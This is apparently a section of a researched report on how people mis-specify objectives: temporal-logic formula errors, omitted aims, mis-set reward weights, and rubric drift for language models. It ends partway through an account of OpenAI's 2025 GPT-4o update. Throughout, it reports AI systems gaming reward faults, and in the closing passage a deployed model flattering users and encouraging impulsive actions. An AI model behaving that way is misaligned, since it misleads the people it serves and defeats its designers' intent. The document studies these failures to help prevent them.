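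Spreadsheet errors are a poor guide to how severe reward errors can be. A wrong formula affects the cells that depend on it, but training can lead an agent to seek out a reward fault in a state it had rarely visited and spend most of its time exploiting it. Other reward faults do no harm. In Hungry Thirsty, where every run lasts 200 steps, lowering all four reward values by the same amount doesn't change the best policy.

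Displays of behaviour are harder to build for rewards than for rules. The text of a rule determines what the house does in each situation, so a program can compare two sets of rules without running them. A reward function only determines a score, so somebody has to compute or train a policy before there is any behaviour to compare. In a game as small as Hungry Thirsty, value iteration could find the best policy for each version of the reward, and the display could show the layouts in which the policies differ. For a self-driving car or a language model, the display would have to compare two trained systems, and the differences would come partly from the training. "Why" questions are hard to answer for the same reason, since the cause of a behaviour may be the reward function, the training or both.

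## Does writing in formal logic prevent errors?

A formula in formal logic has one exact meaning. It sorts every possible run of a system into acceptable or unacceptable without assigning points, so nobody can give a crash too small a penalty. But the writer can still choose the wrong formula. When Greenman and colleagues asked researchers who already knew a widely used logic to translate short English sentences into it, 28% of their formulas were wrong.

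### Four operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how simple statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", become true or false over time. A trace lists which statements are true in each state, and it continues forever. Besides "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒), LTL has four main operators:

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G x | Always: x is true now and in every later state | G wifi: the robot stays within wifi range |
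| F x | Eventually: x is true now or in some later state | F kitchen: the robot visits the kitchen at least once |
| X x | Next: x is true in the next state | X room: the robot is in the meeting room one state from now |
| x U y | Until: y is true now or later, and x is true in every state before that | ¬kitchen U charger: the robot stays out of the kitchen until it has reached the charger |

A statement without an operator is only about the first state. Operators can be combined, and their order matters. G ¬epoxy means that the robot never goes onto the epoxy floor, while ¬G epoxy means only that it doesn't stay there all the time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses GF kitchen for a robot that must keep returning to the kitchen, and G(kitchen ⇒ X room) for one that must go to the meeting room straight after every visit.

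*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that roboticists use LTL because one formula can state what to achieve, what to avoid and in which order. The beginners who listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot had to put it down, could have written F(holding ∧ F delivered). A planning program can then construct behaviour that satisfies the formula. The program's guarantee covers only the formula it received, and depends on how the program matched words to real objects and modelled the robot's actions.

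### Writing formulas and reading them

Greenman and colleagues started their study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic (LTL) with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them. The team reused the most revealing questions in the later rounds, where the questions were about a panel of coloured lights or a locomotive. Most of the researchers who took part in the third round worked in formal methods, which uses mathematics to prove that systems behave correctly.

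| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The two tasks used different questions, which may explain part of the gap between them. The researchers answered only two writing questions each, 58 in total. They had no software to show them what their formulas meant, so error rates could be lower in ordinary work. On the other hand, the formulas were much shorter than those a real robot would need.

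### A missing "always"

The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". More than a third of the wrong formulas were missing an "always" or, in some cases, had one that didn't belong.

Suppose that once a robot detects smoke, its alarm should stay on for good. The correct formula is G(smoke ⇒ G alarm), but the writer leaves out the second G and writes G(smoke ⇒ alarm). This trace shows the difference:

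| State | Smoke | Alarm | smoke ⇒ alarm | smoke ⇒ G alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Off | True | True |
| 2 | Yes | On | True | False |
| 3 and all later states | No | Off | True | True |

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so both columns are true when there is no smoke. The trace satisfies the written formula because the alarm is on in the only state with smoke, but it violates the intended formula in state 2 because the alarm doesn't stay on. A planner that tries to save power could switch off the alarm as soon as the smoke clears and still provably meet the written specification.

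This resembles the confusion of events and states in home-automation rules. The writer thinks of smoke as an event with a lasting effect, but the formula requires the alarm only in states where there is smoke. Leaving out the first G instead would give smoke ⇒ G alarm, which requires the alarm only if there is smoke in state 1.

### "Eventually" and "until"

For one question, participants had to write a formula requiring a red light to be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers wrote versions of F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires a red state after which the light stays off forever, but the light could have come on 50 times before that, because F ("eventually") can refer to the last red state. Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a published robotics paper. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which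 also requires the light to stay off until that red state.

People also had trouble with "until." In the reading questions, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud showed signs of believing that x U y can be true even if y never happens. Others thought that x has to stop when y begins, a belief that everyday English encourages. The talk *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most people would expect the motor to stop there, but the LTL operator doesn't require it.

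Some participants wrote G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. Since G red means that the light never goes off, the formula is true only if the light is off at the start. (Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, which overlooks that case.)

A few errors came from the notation. One version of LTL used "after" for the next-state operator, and students wrote "red after not red" as they would in English. The software accepted this but gave it a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state", which seemed to help, and the maintainers of Alloy, a modelling language, agreed to change the rule that had allowed such formulas.

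### Can people tell whether a specification is safe?

Explaining a formula is easier than working out everything it allows. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on the second, harder task, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL to measured quantities such as distance and allows time limits on its operators.

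Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. If participants judged a specification invalid, they had to say whether it was impossible to satisfy or allowed the team to lose. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, on top of a fixed payment.

On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

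Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. People more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful.

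Participants were too ready to approve specifications. They usually judged the valid ones correctly but missed most of those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is the positive test strategy again, and it misses the fault because only a losing plan can reveal it. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues and found signs of the same bias in people who judged single traces.

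They also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to humans. None had tested this on anyone but the authors. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* likewise relies on inspection to check whether a translated formula expresses what the user wanted. The capture the flag results suggest that inspection would miss many faults, although an engineer who knows the robot well may do better than people who have just learned a game.

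In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's checking with active learning, but concluded that validating systems with the logic was still difficult.

### A version for runs that end

Most tasks end, so some researchers use a version of LTL for finite traces. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested two classes of students on this version, along with 24 people recruited through a research symposium on it. The students got 21% and 25% of their written formulas wrong, and the symposium group got 34% wrong. Expertise did not prevent errors, but the higher error rate doesn't mean that the researchers knew less than the students, because the symposium group had less time and a different selection of questions.

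Finite traces also introduce errors. No finite trace that contains a red state can satisfy the formula G(red ⇒ X(¬red ∧ X red)), because every red state requires another one two states later. Seven answers treated the formula as a description of a blinking light, which it looks like.

In the same study, beginners learning ordinary LTL got 66% of their formulas wrong after only reading a textbook, and 63% wrong on harder questions after a lecture.

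### A tutor built from common errors

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, used the catalogue of errors to build an online tutor. It generates wrong answers by applying known misconceptions to a correct formula. For example, removing the "always" from G(engine ⇒ F headlight) gives engine ⇒ F headlight. A learner who picks this answer sees a trace that shows why it is wrong. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor explains the learner's most likely misconception and gives more practice on it.

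By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of the answers were wrong. A missing or assumed "always" was again the most common problem. The error rate is lower than in the writing studies, but this is weak evidence about the tutor's effect because its questions are multiple choice. The 2026 talk examines whether learners improve as they answer more questions, accounting for each formula's difficulty. There is no comparison group, so any improvement could also come from the course they are taking.

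### Traces that separate two formulas

Another approach lets people judge behaviour without reading a formula. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool for people who ask a language model to write a formula. PICK collects several candidate formulas and computes traces that satisfy some of them but not others. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and the tool normally drops a candidate after two judgements against it. The smoke trace above would work well, because rejecting it counts against the formula with the missing "always".

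In the LTL study, 50 online workers with little or no knowledge of the logic judged traces for three English descriptions, typically 8 to 13 traces per description. The candidates were formulas that people trained in LTL had written for the same descriptions in the two earlier studies of misconceptions. The workers ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained writers. The difference was significant only for the description of the light that comes on exactly once. The comparison also favours the tool, because its users chose among three to nine candidates that always included a correct one, while the trained people wrote from scratch. But picking at random would have been right only about 20% of the time.

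A fairer comparison comes from studies of two other notations: regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and access-control policies, which state who may do what with a resource. In each study, one group of 50 people chose from a list of candidates, while two more groups of 50 judged examples, one with the list in view and one without it.

| Average share correct | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
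|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, four problems | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Access-control policies, three problems | 44% | 65% | 67% |

At least one of the groups that judged examples did significantly better than the list-only group on five of the seven problems. Having the list in view made no significant difference.

In one problem, every candidate formula was wrong. Only 26% of the people who chose from the list said so, whereas 66% to 70% of those who judged examples eliminated every candidate. Some of that advantage may come from the tool dropping candidates too easily, because its users also ended up with no formula more often when a correct one was available. Ending up with no formula is usually safer than accepting a wrong one, since the user knows that something needs fixing.

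The tool finds a case in which two readings differ, which the people checking capture-the-flag specifications failed to do. But it can only find differences between the candidates, so if they all share a fault, the traces may never expose it.

### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, a reward machine is a way to write a reward that depends on what the agent has already done. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as a kind of finite state machine, which is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. For the boat race, the machine could give 1 point for the first lap of the buoys and then move to a second stage, where only crossing the finish line earns points, so further circling would earn nothing. A writer who forgot to include the change of stage would recreate the original fault.

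The experiments in *Reward Machines* show that agents can learn from much less experience when the algorithm uses this structure. They don't measure how well people write reward machines, and user studies of that seem to be lacking. Some methods learn a reward machine from experience, but they still assume a correct labelling function, the program that decides which statements are true at each moment. If the boat's labelling function counts a lap whenever the boat touches the last buoy, the boat can earn the point without going round, even if the writer got every stage right.

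## Why do people leave out requirements and misjudge how much each should count?

In most of the logic studies, participants received the requirement in English and only had to translate it. Someone who writes an objective for a real system must first work out the requirements, and people leave out many that they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what they wanted from an important decision of their own. Their lists covered less than half of what they later recognised as relevant.

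### What people recognise but didn't list

Decision analysts call each thing a person wants from a decision an "objective", and Bond and colleagues use the word this way. This section uses "aim" instead, to avoid confusion with the objective of a learning system.

Participants in all three studies were asked to write down every aim that mattered to them in a decision. They then saw a prepared list of 28 to 31 possible aims, ticked the relevant ones and matched them to the aims they had written down. A ticked aim without a match counted as missed.

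| Decision | People | Aims ticked | On their own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of business school, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of business school, executives | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The first two groups had already chosen their school. The students in the third group were still choosing an internship and had a week to think, with a reminder after about three days, but they missed just as large a share.

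Many of the missed aims were important. In the first study, 71% of participants had missed at least one of the five aims they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the top one. People might rank an aim higher because they remember thinking of it themselves, so participants in the second study waited a week before ranking the aims. Of these participants, 79% had missed one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important. The internship group rated the missed aims at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the aims they had listed.

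Ticking a box is easy, so some participants may have ticked aims they didn't care about. Bond and colleagues think this unlikely, because the answers were anonymous and people wouldn't have rated such aims so highly. They also included an irrelevant aim in the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. But that aim wasn't on the list people had ticked, so its low score shows only that they rated carefully. If participants were too generous when matching their own aims to the list, this would have the opposite effect and hide omissions. One participant counted wanting multicultural, multidisciplinary co-workers as a match for "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers".

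Keeney found similar gaps while helping the disk-drive maker Seagate set the direction of a new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them about customers, shareholders and society, and let them amend their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 aims, and the average executive had mentioned 14 of them (36%). Only one executive had mentioned being a good corporate citizen, the only aim concerning society. The executives approved the combined list as a group instead of each ticking their own aims, so the 36% is a looser measure than the figures for the students.

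None of this work measured whether omissions led to worse decisions. Omissions have a more direct consequence in a reward function, such as those in the driving audit, because an omitted outcome has no effect on the return.

But a longer list doesn't necessarily make a better reward function. Many of the aims on the prepared lists, such as an internship with a structured training programme, were means to something else, and Bond and colleagues counted means and ends alike. Rewarding a means is a form of shaping, and it carries all the risks shown in the bicycle and boat examples.

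### Which prompts help?

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people leave out objectives and how to help them leave out fewer. They first asked 94 students to list their aims in buying a poster, showed them the ones they had missed and asked why. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

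The earlier data support both explanations. Bond and colleagues sorted each prepared list into four categories. For each person, they then ranked the categories by how many aims the person had thought of. If categories made no difference to memory, people in the first study would have thought of an average of 1.84 aims in their best category and 1.36 in their worst. The actual averages were 2.60 and 0.58. People dwelt on one kind of consequence and neglected others, and they missed some aims even in their best category.

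In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed their aims for an internship, an average of 6.4 each, and then received one of six prompts at random. Five of the prompts began by warning that people typically list fewer than half of their aims at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little extra thought.

| Prompt | Aims added | People who added any |
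|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add any" under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply asking people to review the list had little effect, probably because most believed it was complete. Spreadsheet developers are similarly overconfident. The warning increased the number of added aims fivefold, and a high target increased it further. Participants rated the added aims as highly as the original ones.

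Some of the added aims counted in the table may have repeated earlier ones in other words. A smaller study suggests roughly how many were new. Twenty doctoral students listed their aims for a dissertation topic, then tried again under category headings. On the second attempt they added an average of 4.5 aims, which matched 2.9 aims on the prepared list that they had missed the first time. If the same proportion of additions were new when people were asked for nine more aims, that prompt would recover about three missed aims. After their second attempt, the doctoral students still missed about nine of their 22 relevant aims.

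Examples didn't help people list their aims in an experiment with 158 business students. Those who saw four sample aims before they started missed 10.8 relevant aims on average, compared with 7.9 for those who saw none. This fits research on memory in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or rankings, so a more varied set might have done less harm. This matters for reward design because designers often start from someone else's reward function.

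A third group in that experiment wrote their first list under category headings. They listed more aims than the unaided group (12.7 compared with 9.2) but missed as many, so their lists were more detailed but no more complete. Headings may work better on a second attempt, although in the internship experiment, adding them to the warning did not significantly improve the results.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their aims alone, then try to double the number, and only then consult a prepared list, if one exists. Group members should do this separately before they talk, because hearing other people's ideas can draw attention away from their own. The experiments support several of these steps, but nobody tested the whole sequence.

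A prepared list was the most effective aid in these studies, but it can also lead people to include too much, as the display of facts probably did in the study by Rani and colleagues. After using one, a writer needs to check whether each item matters in itself.

### What requirements engineers do about omissions

Software engineers also leave things out when they write requirements for ordinary programs. In *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements*, Anu, Hu and colleagues expanded Reason's scheme of slips, lapses and mistakes into more detailed classes for requirements writing. The classes describe errors in the writer's thinking rather than the gaps they leave in the document.

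In a 2016 survey that Mahaju and colleagues draw on, respondents from 226 companies in ten countries picked the five most common problems in their own work from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements ranked first in the organisers' analysis. The survey is weak evidence about why projects fail, because it rests on opinion and a missing requirement is easy to blame in hindsight.

Mahaju and colleagues classified the remedies that respondents described in this survey and a smaller one. More than half of the remedies changed the process, 23% changed the working environment and 21% tried to change the people. The researchers expect remedies aimed at people to be the least effective, because studies in health care found that reminders to be careful leave the causes of an error in place. Their classification doesn't measure how well the remedies worked.

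There is some evidence that training people in the error classes may reduce their errors. In a classroom experiment, *Using human error information for error prevention* (2018) found that students who understood human errors better made fewer errors in their own requirements documents. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Requirement Error Taxonomy as a Defect Prevention Technique* found that participants who caught more errors in someone else's document, using an earlier taxonomy, made fewer in their own. Both results are correlations within a group, and a more able or more careful student would do better at both tasks even if the training had no effect.

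In *Effectiveness of Human Error Taxonomy during Requirements Inspection* (Anu, Walia and colleagues, 2016), inspectors who used the newer taxonomy found more faults, and found them faster, than those who used the earlier one. This favours the newer version but doesn't show how either compares with using no taxonomy.

The inspectors trace a fault back to the error that caused it, then look for other faults the same error may have caused. This method could also work on reward functions. Suppose a reviewer notices that the boat's reward function has no penalty for ramming other boats, and the designer says they were thinking only about their own boat. The reviewer would then look for other effects on people outside the boat, such as wake that swamps a swimmer.

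The word "requirement" may also narrow people's thinking. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph ran two randomised experiments, with 42 and 34 participants, in which everyone designed a product from the same list of wishes. People who saw the wishes labelled as requirements produced less original but more practical designs than people who saw them labelled as ideas. The experiments didn't measure what people left out, but the effect may extend to that. A designer told that staying in lane is a "requirement" may be less likely to ask what it is for, and so may never consider that the car should swerve to avoid a pedestrian.

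### Checklists, scenarios and imagined failure

Reviewers of a requirements document often use a checklist of general questions. In scenario-based reading, each reviewer instead follows a set procedure for finding one class of fault. Perspective-based reading is a variant in which each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document. A reviewer reading as a tester, for example, drafts test cases and notes where the document lacks the information needed to write them.

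In a 1995 experiment with 48 graduate students, Porter, Votta and Basili found that scenarios led to higher fault detection rates than checklists, and that checklists did no better than reading without any set method. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment two years later and found no advantage for scenarios. Perspective-based reading is meant to work by having readers take different perspectives, so that they find different faults. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin divided 30 students among three perspectives and found no significant difference in the faults that each perspective covered.

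Scenario-based reading may still suit reward functions because a reviewer can check them by calculation, as the driving auditors did when they compared a crash with a parked car. With a checklist question such as "Is the crash penalty large enough?", the reviewer has to judge by eye, which practitioners do badly.

Another approach is the premortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which each member of a team imagines that the project has already failed and writes down what caused it. The method is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave longer explanations of an event when they took it as certain, and that it made little difference whether they imagined it in the past or the future. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other forms of criticism did.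 That could help overconfident writers, but neither experiment showed that people identified more of the faults that would really have occurred.

The designer of a reward function can imagine that the agent has earned the highest possible return and the customer is furious, then ask what the agent did to cause this. To answer, the designer has to look for behaviour that the reward favours and nobody wants, whereas designers usually test cases that should work. There seems to be no experiment on whether this exercise leads designers to write better reward functions.

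### When "twice as important" becomes 40 to 1

Once the writer has a full list of outcomes, they have to decide how much each should count. Suppose that a delivery robot can make between 0 and 100 points of progress in a run and use between 0 and 5 units of energy. The designer considers progress twice as important as energy and writes

return = 2 × progress − 1 × energy.

Going from no progress to full progress changes the return by 2 × 100 = 200. Going from the highest energy use to the lowest changes it by 1 × 5 = 5. Progress therefore has 40 times the effect of energy, although its weight is only twice as large. The designer thought only about the weights, but an outcome's effect on the return depends on its weight multiplied by its range.

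For the full range of progress to count twice as much as the full range of energy, the weights have to satisfy

100 × (weight of progress) = 2 × 5 × (weight of energy),

so the weight of energy must be ten times that of progress, for example 20 and 2. The correction changes which of these two runs is better:

| Run | Progress | Energy | Return with weights 2 and 1 | Return with weights 2 and 20 |
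|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economical | 90 | 1 | 179 | 160 |
| Wasteful | 92 | 4 | 180 | 104 |

With the original weights, a trained robot would use four times as much energy for 2 more points of progress.

The ranges have to cover a whole run, not a single step. If the robot could use 5 units of energy at every step, a run of 200 steps could use 1,000 units, and energy with a weight of 1 would outweigh progress by five to one. The engine penalty in Lunar Lander probably grew too large this way.

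Designers sometimes avoid mismatched units by rescaling every outcome to run from 0 to 1. In the first example, weights of 2 and 1 would then have the intended effect. But suppose the robot gets a stronger motor, which can use up to 10 units in a run, and the designer rescales energy to the new range. The full range now covers twice as much energy, so the weight on energy should rise from 1 to 2. If the designer still thinks of progress as "twice as important" and leaves the weights alone, each unit of energy counts half as much as before, even though the value of energy has not changed.

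Decision analysts use the term "range insensitivity" for the failure to adjust a requirement's weight enough when the range of its possible outcomes changes. In a 1993 experiment, von Nitzsch and Weber varied these ranges and found that people adjusted their judgements of importance too little, if at all. A question such as "How important is energy?" encourages this error because it doesn't specify how much energy is at stake. Fischer found in 1995 that weights followed the range more closely when the method of asking made the range explicit.

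### Splitting an outcome increases its weight

The weight a writer gives an outcome also depends on how finely the writer divides it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt showed people the same decision with some parts broken down into more detailed attributes. People gave those parts more weight in total, even though the extra detail didn't make them more valuable.

Suppose a designer gives safety and comfort a weight of 1 each, so comfort accounts for half of the total. If they replace comfort with smooth acceleration, smooth braking and smooth cornering and give each a weight of 1, comfort now accounts for three quarters. Each weight looks reasonable by itself, so the designer may not notice that their priorities have changed.

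Rubrics with fixed weights are especially prone to this error. In the scheme used by Gunjal and colleagues, every essential item has a weight of 1.0. If the writer splits one essential item about a drug's dose into two, one for the amount and one for the frequency, the dose counts twice as much relative to everything else. The prompts that reduce omission could make this worse. A person who tries to list nine more aims will probably find most of them in the category they know best, so that category will gain weight. One remedy is to set a weight for each broad category first and then divide it among the items inside.

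### Swing weighting

Swing weighting makes the range part of the question. For the delivery robot, the designer would work through these steps:

1. Write down the worst and best realistic value of each outcome over a whole run: 0 and 100 for progress, 5 and 0 for energy.
2. Imagine a run with the worst value of everything.
3. Choose the one outcome they would most like to change (or "swing") from worst to best. Here this is progress, and its swing gets 100 points.
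4. Score the other swings against it. If saving all 5 units of energy is worth half as much as full progress, that swing gets 50 points.
5. Divide each score by the range. Progress gets 100/100 = 1 per point and energy gets 50/5 = 10 per unit.

The result has the same proportions as the corrected weights of 2 and 20. If the stronger motor doubles the range of energy, the designer has to score a swing of 10 units instead of 5. A designer who values every unit equally would give that swing 100 points, so energy would still count 10 points per unit.

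Fischer's result supports the reasoning behind swing weighting, but the method doesn't guarantee accurate answers. A designer can still score a swing without thinking about its size, and splitting an outcome can still inflate its weight. Experiments on weighting have mostly concerned personal or business choices, and no one seems to have tested whether swing weighting leads people to write better reward functions.

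Swing weighting also suits rare disasters less well than some other outcomes. In Knox's driving example, where arriving was worth 10 points, the crash penalty had to be about 2,000. If avoiding a crash scores 100 in swing weighting, arriving should score only 0.5. A designer who prefers round numbers and writes 5 would make the crash penalty ten times too small relative to the reward for arriving. For rare disasters, it is probably safer to ask what crash rate people would accept and calculate the penalty from that, as the driving auditors did.

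Both methods give every unit the same weight, which can be wrong even when the score for the whole range is accurate. The last unit of energy in the battery may matter far more than the first, because without it the robot is stranded. Adding a separate outcome, such as whether the robot gets home, would capture this.

### Deriving the reward from a list of aims

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine these ideas. It presents a three-step process, intended for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning, that starts from a description of the task in ordinary language.

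In the first step, the writer lists every aim they can think of and asks why each one matters, an approach from Keeney's earlier work. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money, so the writer replaces these means with the ends they serve, time and money. The writer then chooses a measure for each end, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

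The measurements can introduce a new error. Shi and Knox give the example of measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These measures could score braking hard to avoid a child as worse than hitting the child, because a heavy car may barely slow down on impact. Shi and Knox acknowledge that a system may game such measures and suggest using several at once.

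In the second step, an algorithm removes redundant measurements. The writer draws a diagram of which variables cause which others and assigns a cost to measuring each one. A variable counts as covered if the writer selects it or if all of its direct causes are covered. Suppose measuring passengers' discomfort requires a survey costing 10, while its two direct causes, harsh braking and sharp cornering, cost 1 each to measure. The cheapest way to cover discomfort is to select both causes, for a total of 2. Shi and Knox prove that a standard method for finding the narrowest bottleneck in a network always finds the cheapest selection.

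This reduces the measurement needed, but it replaces an outcome with its causes, which can undo the first step. Speed is a cause of trip time, and the highway agents trained by Pan and colleagues showed the risk of rewarding speed instead of commuting time. The substitution is safe only if the diagram contains every important cause and the reward combines the causes in the way that they produce the outcome. A weighted sum often can't do that, since trip time, for instance, is distance divided by speed.

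In the third step, the writer sets the weights by choosing between pairs of imaginary trips instead of rating how important each outcome is. For the delivery robot, one question might be whether they would give up 5 points of progress to save one unit of energy. If they would give up 5 points but not 20, energy must count between 5 and 20 times as much per unit as progress. Each answer narrows the range, and the next question tests a value near the middle of what is left. The number of questions is roughly proportional to the number of outcomes, times a factor that rises slowly with the precision required.

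Like swing weighting, these questions specify the amounts at stake, so they should reduce range insensitivity. The standard version also allows no negative weights, as long as the writer defines every variable so that more is better. This would rule out a reward for crashing like the one a Lunar Lander participant wrote.

The resulting answers can be wrong even though Shi and Knox describe them as free of conflict. Every question splits the range of weights that are still possible, so either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. If the writer misreads a question, the process discards the correct weights, and no later answer can contradict the error. With a 5% chance of error on each question, a writer who answers 20 questions has a 64% chance of making at least one error. Repeating some of the questions would reveal some of these errors.

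Shi and Knox report no experiments with people using the process or with agents trained on the results. The first step needs testing most, because it relies on the writer to list every aim, and Bond's participants missed about half of theirs when they tried to do this. Asking why each listed aim matters may uncover a few more, but it starts from the aims the writer already has in mind. The later questions can't reveal omissions, because the imaginary trips differ only in the outcomes the writer has listed.

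## What goes wrong when people write objectives for language models?

People mostly write objectives for language models in ordinary language, as instructions for raters, criteria in a rubric or prompts for a judge. This requires no formal logic and often no numbers. But the writers still have to foresee what a model might write, and many work out what they want only after seeing some of its answers.

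### Instructions written as if to a person

A prompt for a finished model is a specification in ordinary language, like a rubric, and its writer has the same difficulty saying enough. It isn't an objective, though, because nobody trains the model on it. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people who weren't prompting experts try to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. Their tool let participants change the chatbot's instructions and test the changes systematically.

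Participants worked opportunistically. They chatted with the model until something went wrong, reworded the prompt and checked whether that fault had gone. They also generalised too readily from a single success or failure. The reinforcement learning experts in the Hungry Thirsty study worked similarly, although they knew far more about the system they were instructing.

Many of the participants' expectations came from giving instructions to other people. For instance, they preferred to tell the chatbot what to do rather than show it examples. The study had no comparison group. Current models follow plain instructions much better than the chatbot did, so some of these difficulties have probably disappeared, but better models don't change people's habit of stopping after one success.

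A better model can fill in some of what the writer leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts that omitted requirements users cared about. The models met an unstated requirement 41.1% of the time, but prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed. Adding every requirement to the prompt didn't reliably help, because the models had trouble following long lists and some requirements competed with each other. These experiments measure the effects of leaving requirements out, not how often people do it.

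People can learn to state more of what they want. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 30 novices, in which one group learned to write clear and complete requirements and the other received conventional training in prompting. The first group improved by 20% and the second by 1%. Software that rewrites prompts automatically couldn't close the gap, presumably because it had no information about what the writer had left out.

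### Criteria that change during grading

The business students who listed their aims for an internship recognised the ones they had left out as soon as they saw them on a prepared list. Nobody can prepare a full list of aims for a language model, because some faults become apparent only when they appear in the model's output.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe running into this problem while testing EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and generates several candidate checks for each, some as short programs and some as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool then keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks.

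It measures agreement with two numbers. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. If the checks reject 15 of 20 bad outputs and 8 of 80 good ones, coverage is 0.75 and the false failure rate is 0.10. The overall score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.

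Nine industry practitioners tried the tool. As they graded outputs, they added criteria for bad outputs they hadn't expected and reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Suppose a developer asks a model to list the companies named in a post and forbids hashtags. The model returns "Nike", which appears in the post only as "#Nike". The developer has to decide what the rule meant, and may decide differently after seeing ten more cases like it.

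The study was qualitative and doesn't estimate how common drift is or how much it changes the checks. But it casts doubt on the 0.82 in the example, because a developer who changes their mind partway through is comparing the checks with marks that follow two standards.

Drift is a more serious problem in training than in testing. A tester can revise a check whenever a new fault appears, but a designer usually finalizes the rubric before training begins, and training then produces answers unlike any the designer has read.

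### Three errors in training at OpenAI and Google

Developers have published accounts of a few such errors in their own models. The accounts cover only errors that developers noticed and chose to disclose, so they can't show how common each kind is. They are useful because the people who wrote the objective also had access to the training data and could look for the cause.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

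OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the result. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

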